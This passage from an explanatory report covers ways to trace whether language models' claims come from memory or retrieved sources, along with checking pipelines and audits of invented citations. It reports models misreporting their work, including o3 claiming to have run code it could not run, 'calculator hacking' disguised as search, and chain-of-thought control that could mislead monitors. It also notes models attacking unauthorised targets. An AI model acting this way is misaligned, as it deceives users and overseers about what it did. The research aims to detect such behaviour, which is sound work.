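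An early version of the test changed dates in the body of each passage but not in the title. A model could therefore read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" after the body had changed to 2029, and the test would count an answer of 2016 as coming from memory. Abbas and colleagues found the flaw when people checked the labels by hand. Correcting the titles and dropping questions that gave the value away cut the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

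After the correction, three annotators judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5 14B without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority verdict matched the label in 82.8% of cases. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the annotators attributed the answer to memory, but it was automatically labeled as coming from the passages. Most of those answers followed the passage while objecting to it.

A harder problem is that the edit creates a conflict that didn't exist when the model first answered. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of its claims. After the edit, it followed the passages in 191 of those cases and kept the original value in 29. The 191 count as coming from the passages, but the model's memory and the passages agreed before the edit, so the first answer could have come from either or both. The opposite error is also possible, since a model that kept the original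 date may have read it in the original passage and rejected only the altered date.

The range of 1.2–15.7% is therefore best read as how often memory overrides a passage that contradicts it. Memory may contribute to ordinary answers much more often.

### Why support checks miss the difference

Developers often check citations with an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another. Abbas and colleagues gave such a model each claim and the retrieved passages to test whether low support would identify the claims made from memory. Its AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 across the six language models, which is no better than chance. Three other entailment models did no better overall.

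The proposed explanation is post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so a check for agreement will pass. That argument is sound for ordinary use, where the passage does support the claim.

But the experiment doesn't demonstrate this, because the edit had removed the remembered value from the passages. For Qwen2.5 7B, none of the passages cited for the 35 claims from memory contained the claimed value, while 96.5% of the cited claims from passages had a citation that did. A program that searched the cited passage for the year would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment model, however, gave the claims from memory higher average support (0.33) than the claims from passages (0.21). A better checker could fix this failure to detect a wrong number, but it could not fix the problem in ordinary use.

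### Deleting parts of the input

A support check looks only at text. *ContextCite* instead tests how the model responds when parts of the input are missing. It splits the input into sentences, deletes a random selection of them and measures the probability that the model would still write the same statement. After repeating this at least 32 times, it fits a simple formula:

$$\log\frac{P(v)}{1-P(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

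Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $P(v)$ is the probability of the original statement given the sentences present. The weight $w_i$ estimates how much sentence $i$ contributes. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random deletions were enough to identify the two that mattered most.

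In tests on two small models, ContextCite predicted the effect of deleting parts of the input better than attention weights or text similarity. It also identified planted malicious instructions as the most influential part of the input more than 95% of the time. Because it doesn't rely on the model's citations, it can reveal the influence of a passage the model never cited.

ContextCite did badly at identifying the claims that Abbas and colleagues labelled as coming from memory. On Qwen2.5 7B, its AUROC was 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. The two methods can disagree when memory and the passage are each enough to produce the claim. In the bridge example, if a model can produce 1932 from memory and the leaflet also gives that date, deleting the leaflet changes little, which suggests memory. If the same model gives the new date when the leaflet is edited, the substitution test labels the claim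 as coming from the passage. Both results are valid, because deletion tests whether the model needs the leaflet, while substitution tests which source prevails when the two conflict.

### How useful a warning would be

Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods. The best ones ran the model with and without the passages and compared its probabilities at the disputed value, with an average AUROC of 0.79. Comparing whole sentences reduced this to 0.67–0.70, because most words in a sentence have nothing to do with the date.

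In practice, nobody would tell a detector which value to examine. When Abbas and colleagues made it scan every number in the answer, the AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The detector also did worse on claims that the model could produce without the passages, where detection matters most. Its AUROC was 0.65 on those claims and 0.81 on the rest. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector measures what a model knows more than what it used.

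Even a better detector would give many false warnings, because most claims come from the passages. Suppose that 8.2% of 1,000 claims come from memory, as in the test of Qwen2.5 7B, and that a detector catches 70% of them but also flags 25% of the others. (The last two figures are assumptions for the sake of the example.)

| | From memory | From passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 57 | 230 | 287 |
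| Not flagged | 25 | 688 | 713 |
| Total | 82 | 918 | 1,000 |

Of the 287 flags, 57 are correct, or about one in five. For half of the flags to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 25% to about 6% while still catching as many of the claims made from memory.

Whether one in five is good enough depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let a missed claim from memory cost $c$ times as much as a needless flag, and let $p$ be the share of flags that are right. An average flag then saves $pc$ and costs $1-p$, so flagging pays only if

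$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

If a missed claim and a false flag do equal harm, a detector is worth using only when more than half its flags are right. If a missed claim does three times as much harm as a false flag, the threshold is 25%, and the detector in the example still doesn't meet it. At five times the harm, the threshold falls to about 17%, and the detector is worth using.

On the main dataset, too few of the flags from Abbas and colleagues' own detector were right for flagging to help when a missed claim and a needless flag count equally. At best, 45% were right, for Qwen2.5 14B, so flagging made the overall account of where claims came from less accurate for every model. With unequal weights, the largest benefit was a 46% reduction in weighted error for Qwen2.5 14B, but this required flagging 35% of claims and treating a missed claim as five times as bad as a needless flag. Someone preparing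 a legal filing might accept that, but a person asking casual questions would probably start to ignore the flags.

### Output probabilities and internal probes

Abbas and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities did not usefully indicate a claim's origin while the passages were in the input. They measured the probability of the disputed value and the entropy at that point, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. For five of the six models, neither measure was distinguishable from chance. The sixth, Qwen2.5 0.5B, had only six claims from memory. Without the passages, the same measures had AUROCs of 0.61–0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

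Suppose a model gives 1932 a probability of 0.6 as the date of a bridge that was in its training data, and 0.01 as the date of one that wasn't. If a leaflet stating that date is added to the input, both probabilities rise to 0.95. Someone who sees only the later probabilities can't tell which bridge was in the training data.

This seems to contradict Brink and colleagues' finding that a probe could distinguish the two sources while the passage was in the input, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

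| | Abbas and colleagues | Brink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Probability or entropy at one token | Thousands of internal activations |
| Task | Dates and other numbers, often available from both sources | Names available from only one source |
| Label | Whether the answer survived an edit | Which source contained the name |

Many different internal states can lead to the same probability of 0.95, so activations may contain information that the output lacks. Abbas and colleagues did not test methods that read internal states, and they acknowledge that such methods might succeed. Their finding therefore rules out only simple measures of the output.

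However, the probe had the easier task. It did less well on passages that conflicted with the model's memory, which more closely resemble Abbas and colleagues' edited passages. Neither the probe nor Afendulev and colleagues' cache experiments showed which source a model uses when both contain the answer.

Researchers could compare the approaches by recording a model's activations when it first answers, then editing the retrieved passages to see which answers change. If a probe of those activations predicted the changes better than a measure of what the model can answer without documents, the activations would reflect more than whether the model already knew the answer.

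## Tests of tool use and verification layers

When a model searches the web, runs a program or uses a calculator, the work happens outside the network, where software can record it. That record can show where a claim came from when the answer's wording and a probe cannot. Developers also check finished answers, but these checks test whether a claim is true or supported and mostly do not show where it came from.

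### The record of a tool call

A language model can only write text, so it uses a tool by writing a request to run it. Suppose a user uploads the council leaflet, which gives the bridge's length as 1,149 feet, and asks for the length in metres.

1. The model writes a request that names the calculator and gives the input 1149 × 0.3048, then stops.
2. Software outside the model reads the request and runs the calculator.
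3. The software adds the result, 350.2152, to the model's input.
4. The model writes its answer with the result in its context.

The software that runs a model's tools can log every step, and in a well-built system the model can't alter the log. The log proves that a calculator ran and what it returned, but not that the model used the result in its answer.

| Request in the log | Result in the log | Answer | What happened |
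|---|---|---|---|
| 1149 × 0.3048 | 350.2152 | "I calculated a length of 350 metres." | The answer matches the result |
| 1149 × 0.3048 | 350.2152 | "I calculated a length of 305 metres." | The model misreported the result |
| 1194 × 0.3048 | 363.9312 | "I calculated a length of 364 metres." | The model miscopied the leaflet |
| None | None | "I calculated a length of 350 metres." | The calculator never ran |

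A program that only checked for a calculator call would accept 305 metres. If it also compared the answer with the logged result, it would catch that mistake but still accept 364 metres, because the calculator gave the right result for the wrong input. To catch that as well, the program has to compare the calculator's input with the leaflet.

Even a matching number doesn't show that the model relied on the calculator, since the model may have remembered that the bridge is 350 metres long. An experimenter could change the calculator's result and see whether the model's answer changes to match, but this test would be as ambiguous as Abbas and colleagues' edits to retrieved passages.

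A made-up tool result can look real, so it also matters who wrote the record. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a model to simulate tools so that they could test OpenAI's unreleased models on coding tasks without access to live systems. When a third model was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The simulating model had past tool results and a copy of the code in which it could run commands, among other aids. Without them, its runs passed as real only 11.6% of the time. A tool result that appears only in a model's answer is therefore weak evidence that a tool ran.

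### Claims of work that never happened

Transluce, an AI research organisation, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had completed tasks when it hadn't, and made up past experiences.

OpenAI tested models on tasks they couldn't complete. In one test, it removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and counted the responses that misrepresented what the model had done or thought.

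| Test | Measure | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing images | Deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench | Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on similar tasks, with missing inputs, disabled tools and impossible coding jobs, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The large improvements may therefore be partly due to how closely the tests resembled the training. The gain on AbstentionBench, which covers many other kinds of unanswerable questions, was much smaller.

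Newer models do better on tests of this kind. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misreports its work on coding tasks about four times as often as Astra. When a task calls for a search but the search tool is unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol fails to mention this about ten times as often as Astra. These ratios don't show the underlying rates, so a tenfold gap could mean 50% versus 5% or 1% versus 0.1%. OpenAI also chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage it, so false reports should be less common in ordinary use.

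Williams and colleagues estimated how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use of ChatGPT. They sampled real conversations and used GPT-5 Thinking to label the model's final response in each. The table shows cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting whether work is complete | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 322.3 |
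| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 lied about tools in roughly one response in 480. Many responses need no tools, so the rate among those that involved them must be higher. The sample left out conversations with file attachments, so it can't be used to measure how often models claim to have read a file they never opened. The rate appears to have tripled since GPT-5.2, but the increase is hard to attribute to the model alone because OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models, and rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between models.

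The last row of the table shows what Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model opens the browser tool, uses it for arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched the web. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". A log that recorded only "browser used" would support the false impression that the model had searched, but including the request would reveal that the model had entered a sum instead of a search query.

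### Checking an answer claim by claim

Logs cover only the work done with tools. The rest of an answer needs a different check, and the most direct is to look up each claim. FActScore, a 2023 method, splits a biography into short factual statements and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, a 2024 method unrelated to the citation system of the same name, uses web searches instead of Wikipedia.

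OpenAI used a similar procedure for GPT-5, with o3 as the checker.

1. o3 lists every factual claim in the answer that is relevant to the question.
2. Software groups the claims into batches of ten.
3. For each batch, o3 receives the claims, the question and the full answer, and uses a browser to mark each claim as true, false or unsure.

An answer with $n$ claims needs $1 + \lceil n/10 \rceil$ runs of o3, plus the searches within each run. For an answer with 43 claims, that is six runs. Including the full answer helps with claims such as "It opened in 1932", which mean little on their own.

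OpenAI also used a model with web access to check answers to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and had people judge the same claims independently. The people agreed with the checker on 75% of claims. If each claim is either right or wrong, one of the two must be mistaken in every disagreement, so together they made at least 25 mistakes per 100 claims. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the checker tended to catch more errors than the people did, but this inspection couldn't reveal mistakes that both had made. People also judged only the claims the checker had extracted, so the 75% doesn't account for any it missed.

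As measured by the checker, GPT-5 Thinking had a 65% lower share of claims with an error than o3, and 78% fewer responses with a major error. OpenAI reports claims and responses separately because a low error rate per claim can still leave errors in many answers. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 40 claims has a 55% chance ($1 - 0.98^{40}$) of containing at least one error.

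Counting errors per claim also favours models that leave out whatever they are unsure of. On open-ended questions, GPT-5 Thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. On SimpleQA, which asks for specific facts, it was wrong on 40% of questions without web access, compared with 46% for o3. A model that is writing a biography can skip the subject's birthday, but one that has to answer a question about the birthday must either give a date or abstain. (The two tests also used different questions and graders, so this can explain only part of the contrast.)

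### Asking again and comparing meanings

Some checks need no outside source. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled several answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues later did, then measured how widely the answers were spread across the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each one implies the other, which a model can judge. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the semantic entropy is

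$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose a model says in ten attempts that the bridge opened in 1932 six times, in 1934 three times and in 1936 once. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

It would be 0 if all ten answers gave 1932, even in ten different wordings, and 2.30 if they gave ten different years.

For long answers, Farquhar and colleagues extract the claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions. This takes a lot of computation. With one question per claim and ten samples per question, checking an answer with ten claims requires 100 new samples, plus comparisons between them.

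Farquhar and colleagues aimed the method at confabulations, which they define as wrong and arbitrary answers that change with the random draw. It can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. If many web pages in the training corpus gave the year as 1934, all ten answers might agree on 1934. Consistency, like a confidence score, doesn't reveal a claim's origin.

### A second model as judge

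A developer can give the question and answer to a second model and ask it whether the answer is correct, or whether it misrepresents what the first model did. This takes one run per answer and works for questions that have no answer key. But the second model's verdict is also generated text, so someone has to check how accurate it is.

OpenAI used a judge to look for deception in models' chains of thought in real use. The judge flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. On a set of test conversations, 81% of its flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. If the same rates held in real use, the judge would have correctly flagged about 1.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses ($2.1 \times 0.81$), and about 2.0% would be deceptive, including those it missed ($1.7 / 0.84$). But the share of correct flags depends on how common deception is, so it could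 be lower in real use than in the test conversations.

The only category of deception in which GPT-5 Thinking did worse than o3 was deciding not to cite sources when instructed to. OpenAI found that in many of these cases there was no relevant source to cite. Omitting the citation then misleads the reader less than inventing one, but it would be better for the model to say that it had no source.

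Two judges can also disagree because they measure different things. In one test of GPT-5.4, OpenAI supplied a hint, then used one model to check the chain of thought for signs that GPT-5.4 had used the hint and another to judge whether the hint had influenced the final answer. The chain of thought often mentioned the hint and appeared to use it, but the second judge found no effect on the answer, so the test counted the first judge as wrong. OpenAI attributes much of this disagreement to the mismatch between the judges, but can't rule out that GPT-5.4 overstated its use of the hint. OpenAI is dropping the test until it has improved the grading.

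Judges that rely on a model's chain of thought can also be misled if the model can control what it writes there. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about how to write them in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. A record of actions is harder to disguise. In one test, OpenAI looked at runs in which GPT-6 models had broken into a target they were not supposed to attack. According to OpenAI, a judge with the full record detected every case, probably because the actions themselves revealed the attack.

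### Errors that checkers share

If a model and its checker learned from the same web pages, they may have learned the same false statements. The checker will then approve the errors it should catch. A test of its average accuracy may not reveal this. In the invented example below, a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and each checker classifies 900 correctly.

| | Checker with independent errors | Checker with shared errors |
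|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted | 10 | 60 |
| True claims rejected | 90 | 40 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 100 |
| Share of accepted claims that are false | 1.2% | 6.5% |

Both checkers are 90% accurate, but the one that shares the model's errors lets through six times as many false claims. That checker may look better to users because it rejects fewer true claims. Combining the votes of three such checkers would help little if all three had learned the same falsehood.

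OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 Thinking with o3 could have this problem because o3 also did the checking. If o3 overlooked its own misconceptions, the test would understate o3's error rate, and the real gap between the models would be larger. If GPT-5 Thinking had inherited some of those misconceptions, o3 would miss them in its answers too. A test in the GPT-6 Astra card directly measures whether a new model repeats an earlier model's factual errors, using conversations in which users reported them. OpenAI reports that Astra repeats these errors significantly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

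A checker that can search depends less on what it learned in training, so o3's browser reduces the risk of shared errors. But the search may still return the same mistaken page that both models trained on, or a newer page that someone wrote with a model's help. For the bridge, a photograph of the plaque or a council record from 1932 would be a better check than ten more web pages.

### Running code and checking proofs

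Programs and proofs can be checked without relying on a model's judgement. If a model claims that its code passes all the tests, software can run them and compare the results with the claim. This catches false reports like those OpenAI provokes in its coding evaluations, as long as the model can't change the tests.

A successful run shows only what a program does with the inputs it received. Suppose a bridge opened on 14 May 1932 and a user asks on 1 March 2026 how old it is. A program that subtracts 1932 from 2026 runs without error and returns 94, which is the difference between the calendar years, but the bridge is still 93. Tests can catch this mistake only if they include a date before the anniversary.

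Formal proof checking gives a stronger guarantee for mathematics. A person or a model writes the statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. The program rejects a proof with even one invalid step, no matter who wrote it or how convincing the step looks to a reader.

The weak point is the translation from ordinary language. Lean can verify that 1928 + 4 = 1932, but not that work on the bridge began in 1928. It will also accept that 1932 − 2026 = 0 for natural numbers, because their subtraction stops at zero in Lean. A model that put the years in the wrong order when formalising the bridge's age could therefore prove that the bridge is zero years old. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original claim.

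These are the rough costs of each method for an answer with ten claims.

| Method | Extra work | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim search | Two model runs in OpenAI's procedure, plus searches | Errors that web pages repeat |
| Semantic entropy | About 100 short answers, plus comparisons | Errors the model makes every time |
| Model judge | One model run | Errors the judge shares |
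| Running code | One run for each calculation, usually cheap | A program that solves the wrong problem |
| Proof checking | A formal version of each mathematical claim, often hard to write but quick to check | A formal statement that differs from the claim |

### Three sentences through a pipeline

A developer can combine logs and checks to label each sentence of an answer. A simple pipeline could do this for the following reply from a model that has the leaflet and a calculator: 'The bridge "opened to traffic on 14 May 1932". It is about 350 metres long. It was the first steel bridge in the county.'

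1. Software splits the answer into sentences and picks out quotations and numbers.
2. It searches the logged leaflet for the exact words of each quotation. If it finds them, it labels the sentence "quoted".
3. For each remaining number, it looks in the tool log for a result that rounds to that number. It then checks that the inputs came from the leaflet or from a list of standard conversion factors. If both checks pass, it labels the sentence "computed".
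4. It labels everything else "unverified".

| Sentence | Label | What the logs show | What the checks add | What rests on the model's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening date | Quoted | The leaflet was in the input | The exact words appear in it | That the words refer to this bridge |
| Length | Computed | The calculator returned 350.2152 for 1149 × 0.3048 | The result rounds to 350, and the leaflet contains 1,149 | That 1,149 feet is the length of the whole bridge |
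| First steel bridge | Unverified | Nothing about the claim | Nothing | The whole claim |

If the model had written 305 metres, the software would have labelled the sentence "unverified" even though the calculator had run. If the developer had instead asked the model to label its own sentences, all three labels would have depended on the model's own report, and it could have marked a guessed length as "computed".

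The pipeline can still make mistakes. The leaflet might give 1,149 feet as the length of only the main span, or the quoted sentence might refer to a neighbouring bridge. The software would also label all of "The bridge, the first steel one in the county, is about 350 metres long" as "computed" unless it split the sentence into separate claims.

Suppose the developer adds a web search for unverified sentences, and it finds a county history that confirms the claim about steel bridges. The software could then change the label to "supported", and a reader would have good reason to believe the sentence. But the search, like citations that a system adds to a finished answer, came too late to influence what the model wrote, so the origin of the sentence is as uncertain as before.

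The labels "quoted" and "computed" also leave some uncertainty, because they record only that the answer matches the logs. A long exact quotation almost certainly came from the leaflet, but a model could have remembered a single year or a round number. The software can remove this doubt for the length by having the model write a placeholder and replacing it with the rounded result from the log. The number would then come from the calculator, whatever the model remembered, though the model would still have chosen what to calculate.

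## Audits and case reports of deployed systems

People outside an AI company can usually see only a product's answers, not its logs or activations. They can check whether a cited source exists and supports the claim, but not whether the model used it. A reference to a nonexistent paper or court case is still strong evidence that the model generated the reference rather than retrieving or remembering it. Auditors have looked for such references in models' answers and in scientific papers, and courts have found them in legal filings.

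### Real sources that don't support the claim

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested how often the sources that models cite support what the models write. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model generates two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction for the model under test to cite sources for its factual claims.

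For the first three subjects, a pipeline built around GPT-5-mini judges the answers claim by claim.

1. It extracts claims that come with a reference.
2. It searches the web in up to five rounds, downloads the most promising pages and PDFs, and keeps the most relevant 1,500 words or so.
3. It decides whether the reference exists and has the right details.
4. It decides whether the source supports the claim.

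A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. The term therefore means "unsupported" here and includes true statements with the wrong citation. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues judged answers to only 100 opening questions per subject and five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model in each subject. For programming, the judge checks the whole answer for invented packages and functions.

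These are the results for research questions. The last column is the third column minus the first, which gives the share of claims whose reference is correct but doesn't support them.

| Model | Wrong reference | Unsupported content | Either | Correct reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
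| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |

Web search removed most of the wrong references from both models' answers, but in GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers it barely changed the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. Someone who checked only that each cited paper existed would have passed 93.6% of the claims that model made with search, about half of which were unsupported.

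One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. When a model retrieves only a paper's title and summary, any further detail it attaches to the reference comes from memory or is made up. Claude also cited more encyclopedia-type pages and GPT more research papers, which probably explains part of the difference between them.

Averaged over all four subjects, search cut Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% and GPT-5.2 Thinking's from 53.8% to 38.2%. But GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate on legal questions was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it, and Opus 4.5's rate on programming questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0% with search.

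Differences as small as those two may be noise. When two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from research answers, the judge matched their agreed verdict on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content. The judge's errors would have to be far larger to produce the drop in Opus 4.5's content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. The percentages come from asking late-2025 models difficult questions with an instruction to cite, so they don't estimate how often current models make unsupported claims in everyday use.

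In Fan and colleagues' three-turn format, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones. The invented references had become part of the context, like the guessed bridge date that a model goes on to use in a subtraction.

A separate test of when models decline to answer used 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers that don't exist and others about real but obscure ones. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess on the obscure ones. We would expect this from Lindsey and colleagues' account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a faintly familiar name can suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact. Fan and colleagues give a compatible explanation, which is that obscure items leave some traces in the training data, so a guess could be right.

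### How abstaining changes a hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, uses "hallucination rate" for a different quantity. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and tests what models know without looking anything up. The rate is

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

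The formula excludes right answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. A separate score, the Omniscience Index, uses the same rule as TruthRL's reward (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, 0 for declining) and runs from −100 to 100.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the highest accuracy, both at 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. The rest of this table follows from those figures, with some rounding.

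| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | About 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | About −10 |

The two models answered about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 guessed more often. At launch, only three frontier models scored above zero, which is the score for declining every question. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, answered more questions correctly than its rivals, but it also gave wrong answers more often and declined to answer less often.

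This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so it differs from the chance that an answer is wrong. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other ten. Its hallucination rate is 100%. A second model gets 40 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30, so its rate is only 50%, yet it gives three times as many wrong answers. The rate is useful for judging whether a model will detect that it needs help. According to *AA-Omniscience*, models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, with lower accuracy but a low hallucination rate, may suit systems with search tools, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look up the fact.

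### News answers and search results

News is a hard test for a system that relies on memory, because recent events happen after its training. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rate about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers. About 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing attributions or links to articles that didn't support the statement, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing.

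Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran a simpler test the same year. It gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Over 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The Tow Center had chosen only excerpts that led to the original article within the first three results of a Google search. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

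Both audits describe products from 2025. A later test suggests some improvement, though it covered general facts rather than news. The New York Times commissioned the AI company Oumi to test Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* reports that the summaries were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. Nearly 400 of the Gemini 3 answers were still marked wrong, though some of these may be due to faults in the benchmark, which has an estimated error rate of about 3%.

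A system that reports its source accurately can still repeat a claim the source had no basis for. Search Engine Journal describes how Perplexity gave Lily Ray, who writes about search, an answer about a nonexistent September 2025 "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system. Perplexity cited two AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs. In February 2026, the BBC's Thomas Germain published a page that named him the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs and described a championship he had invented. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Claude did not.

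Perplexity had retrieved its claim from blog posts and cited them correctly, so a reader would have had to check where the posts got the claim to learn that the update didn't exist.

### Invented references in published papers

Scholarly databases make it possible to check whether millions of references exist. The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections: the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

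They first searched for each title in two large databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o mini then removed references to non-academic sources, such as websites. Software searched again with cleaner titles. After these steps, 1.54% remained unmatched, and they searched for those titles in Google Scholar.

Ordinary problems, such as a misread PDF or an obscure journal, keep some references from being matched in any search. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before language models came into wide use, and treated the excess as an estimate of the share that was invented. They didn't label individual references as invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. They estimate 146,932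 invented references for 2025 across the four collections.

The evidence that language models caused the rise is indirect but fairly strong. The unmatched share was stable until late 2022 and then climbed. The excess was larger in fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with more of those signs. The invented titles also had shorter author lists than usual, biased towards researchers who were already prominent.

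Two audits led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University flagged individual references as invented. The first, in *The Lancet*, covered 2.47 million papers in PubMed Central. The second, in *PNAS*, covered 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computer science. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports the share of papers with at least one invented reference.

| Audit | 2023 | Early 2026 |
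|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 277 |
| *PNAS* | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 435 |

According to Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), two experts manually checked a random 400 of the 1,135 references flagged by the *PNAS* team's software and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious, which suggests about 970 in all. Most affected papers had only one or two, but 27 papers with at least five accounted for more than a third of the total. The audit doesn't establish that AI produced the fictitious references.

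The audits show that invented references have increased, but their counts differ widely. The *Lancet* team flagged 4,046 references in PubMed Central over more than three years, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in the same archive for August 2025 alone. At the end of 2025, the *Lancet* team found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. With an average of 39 checked references per paper, that is about 0.013% of references, roughly a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%.

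The difference probably comes from the methods. A team that accuses particular papers has reason to flag only clear cases, so it will miss some. An estimate based on the excess includes more cases, but it also counts anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022, perhaps including real references that a model had reworded too heavily to match. The true figure for PubMed Central may well be between the two, and the twentyfold gap is a reason not to quote either as the rate.

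Editors and moderators catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When they compared bioRxiv preprints with the versions later published in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained. The Decoder reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers identified in the *Lancet* audit.

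An invented reference can gain a Google Scholar entry once it is in print, because Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries with no real publication behind them. They accepted a title as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so their estimate would miss an invented reference that enough authors had copied. A later model could also learn such a reference from its training corpus and then recall it accurately.

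### Better models and worse reference lists

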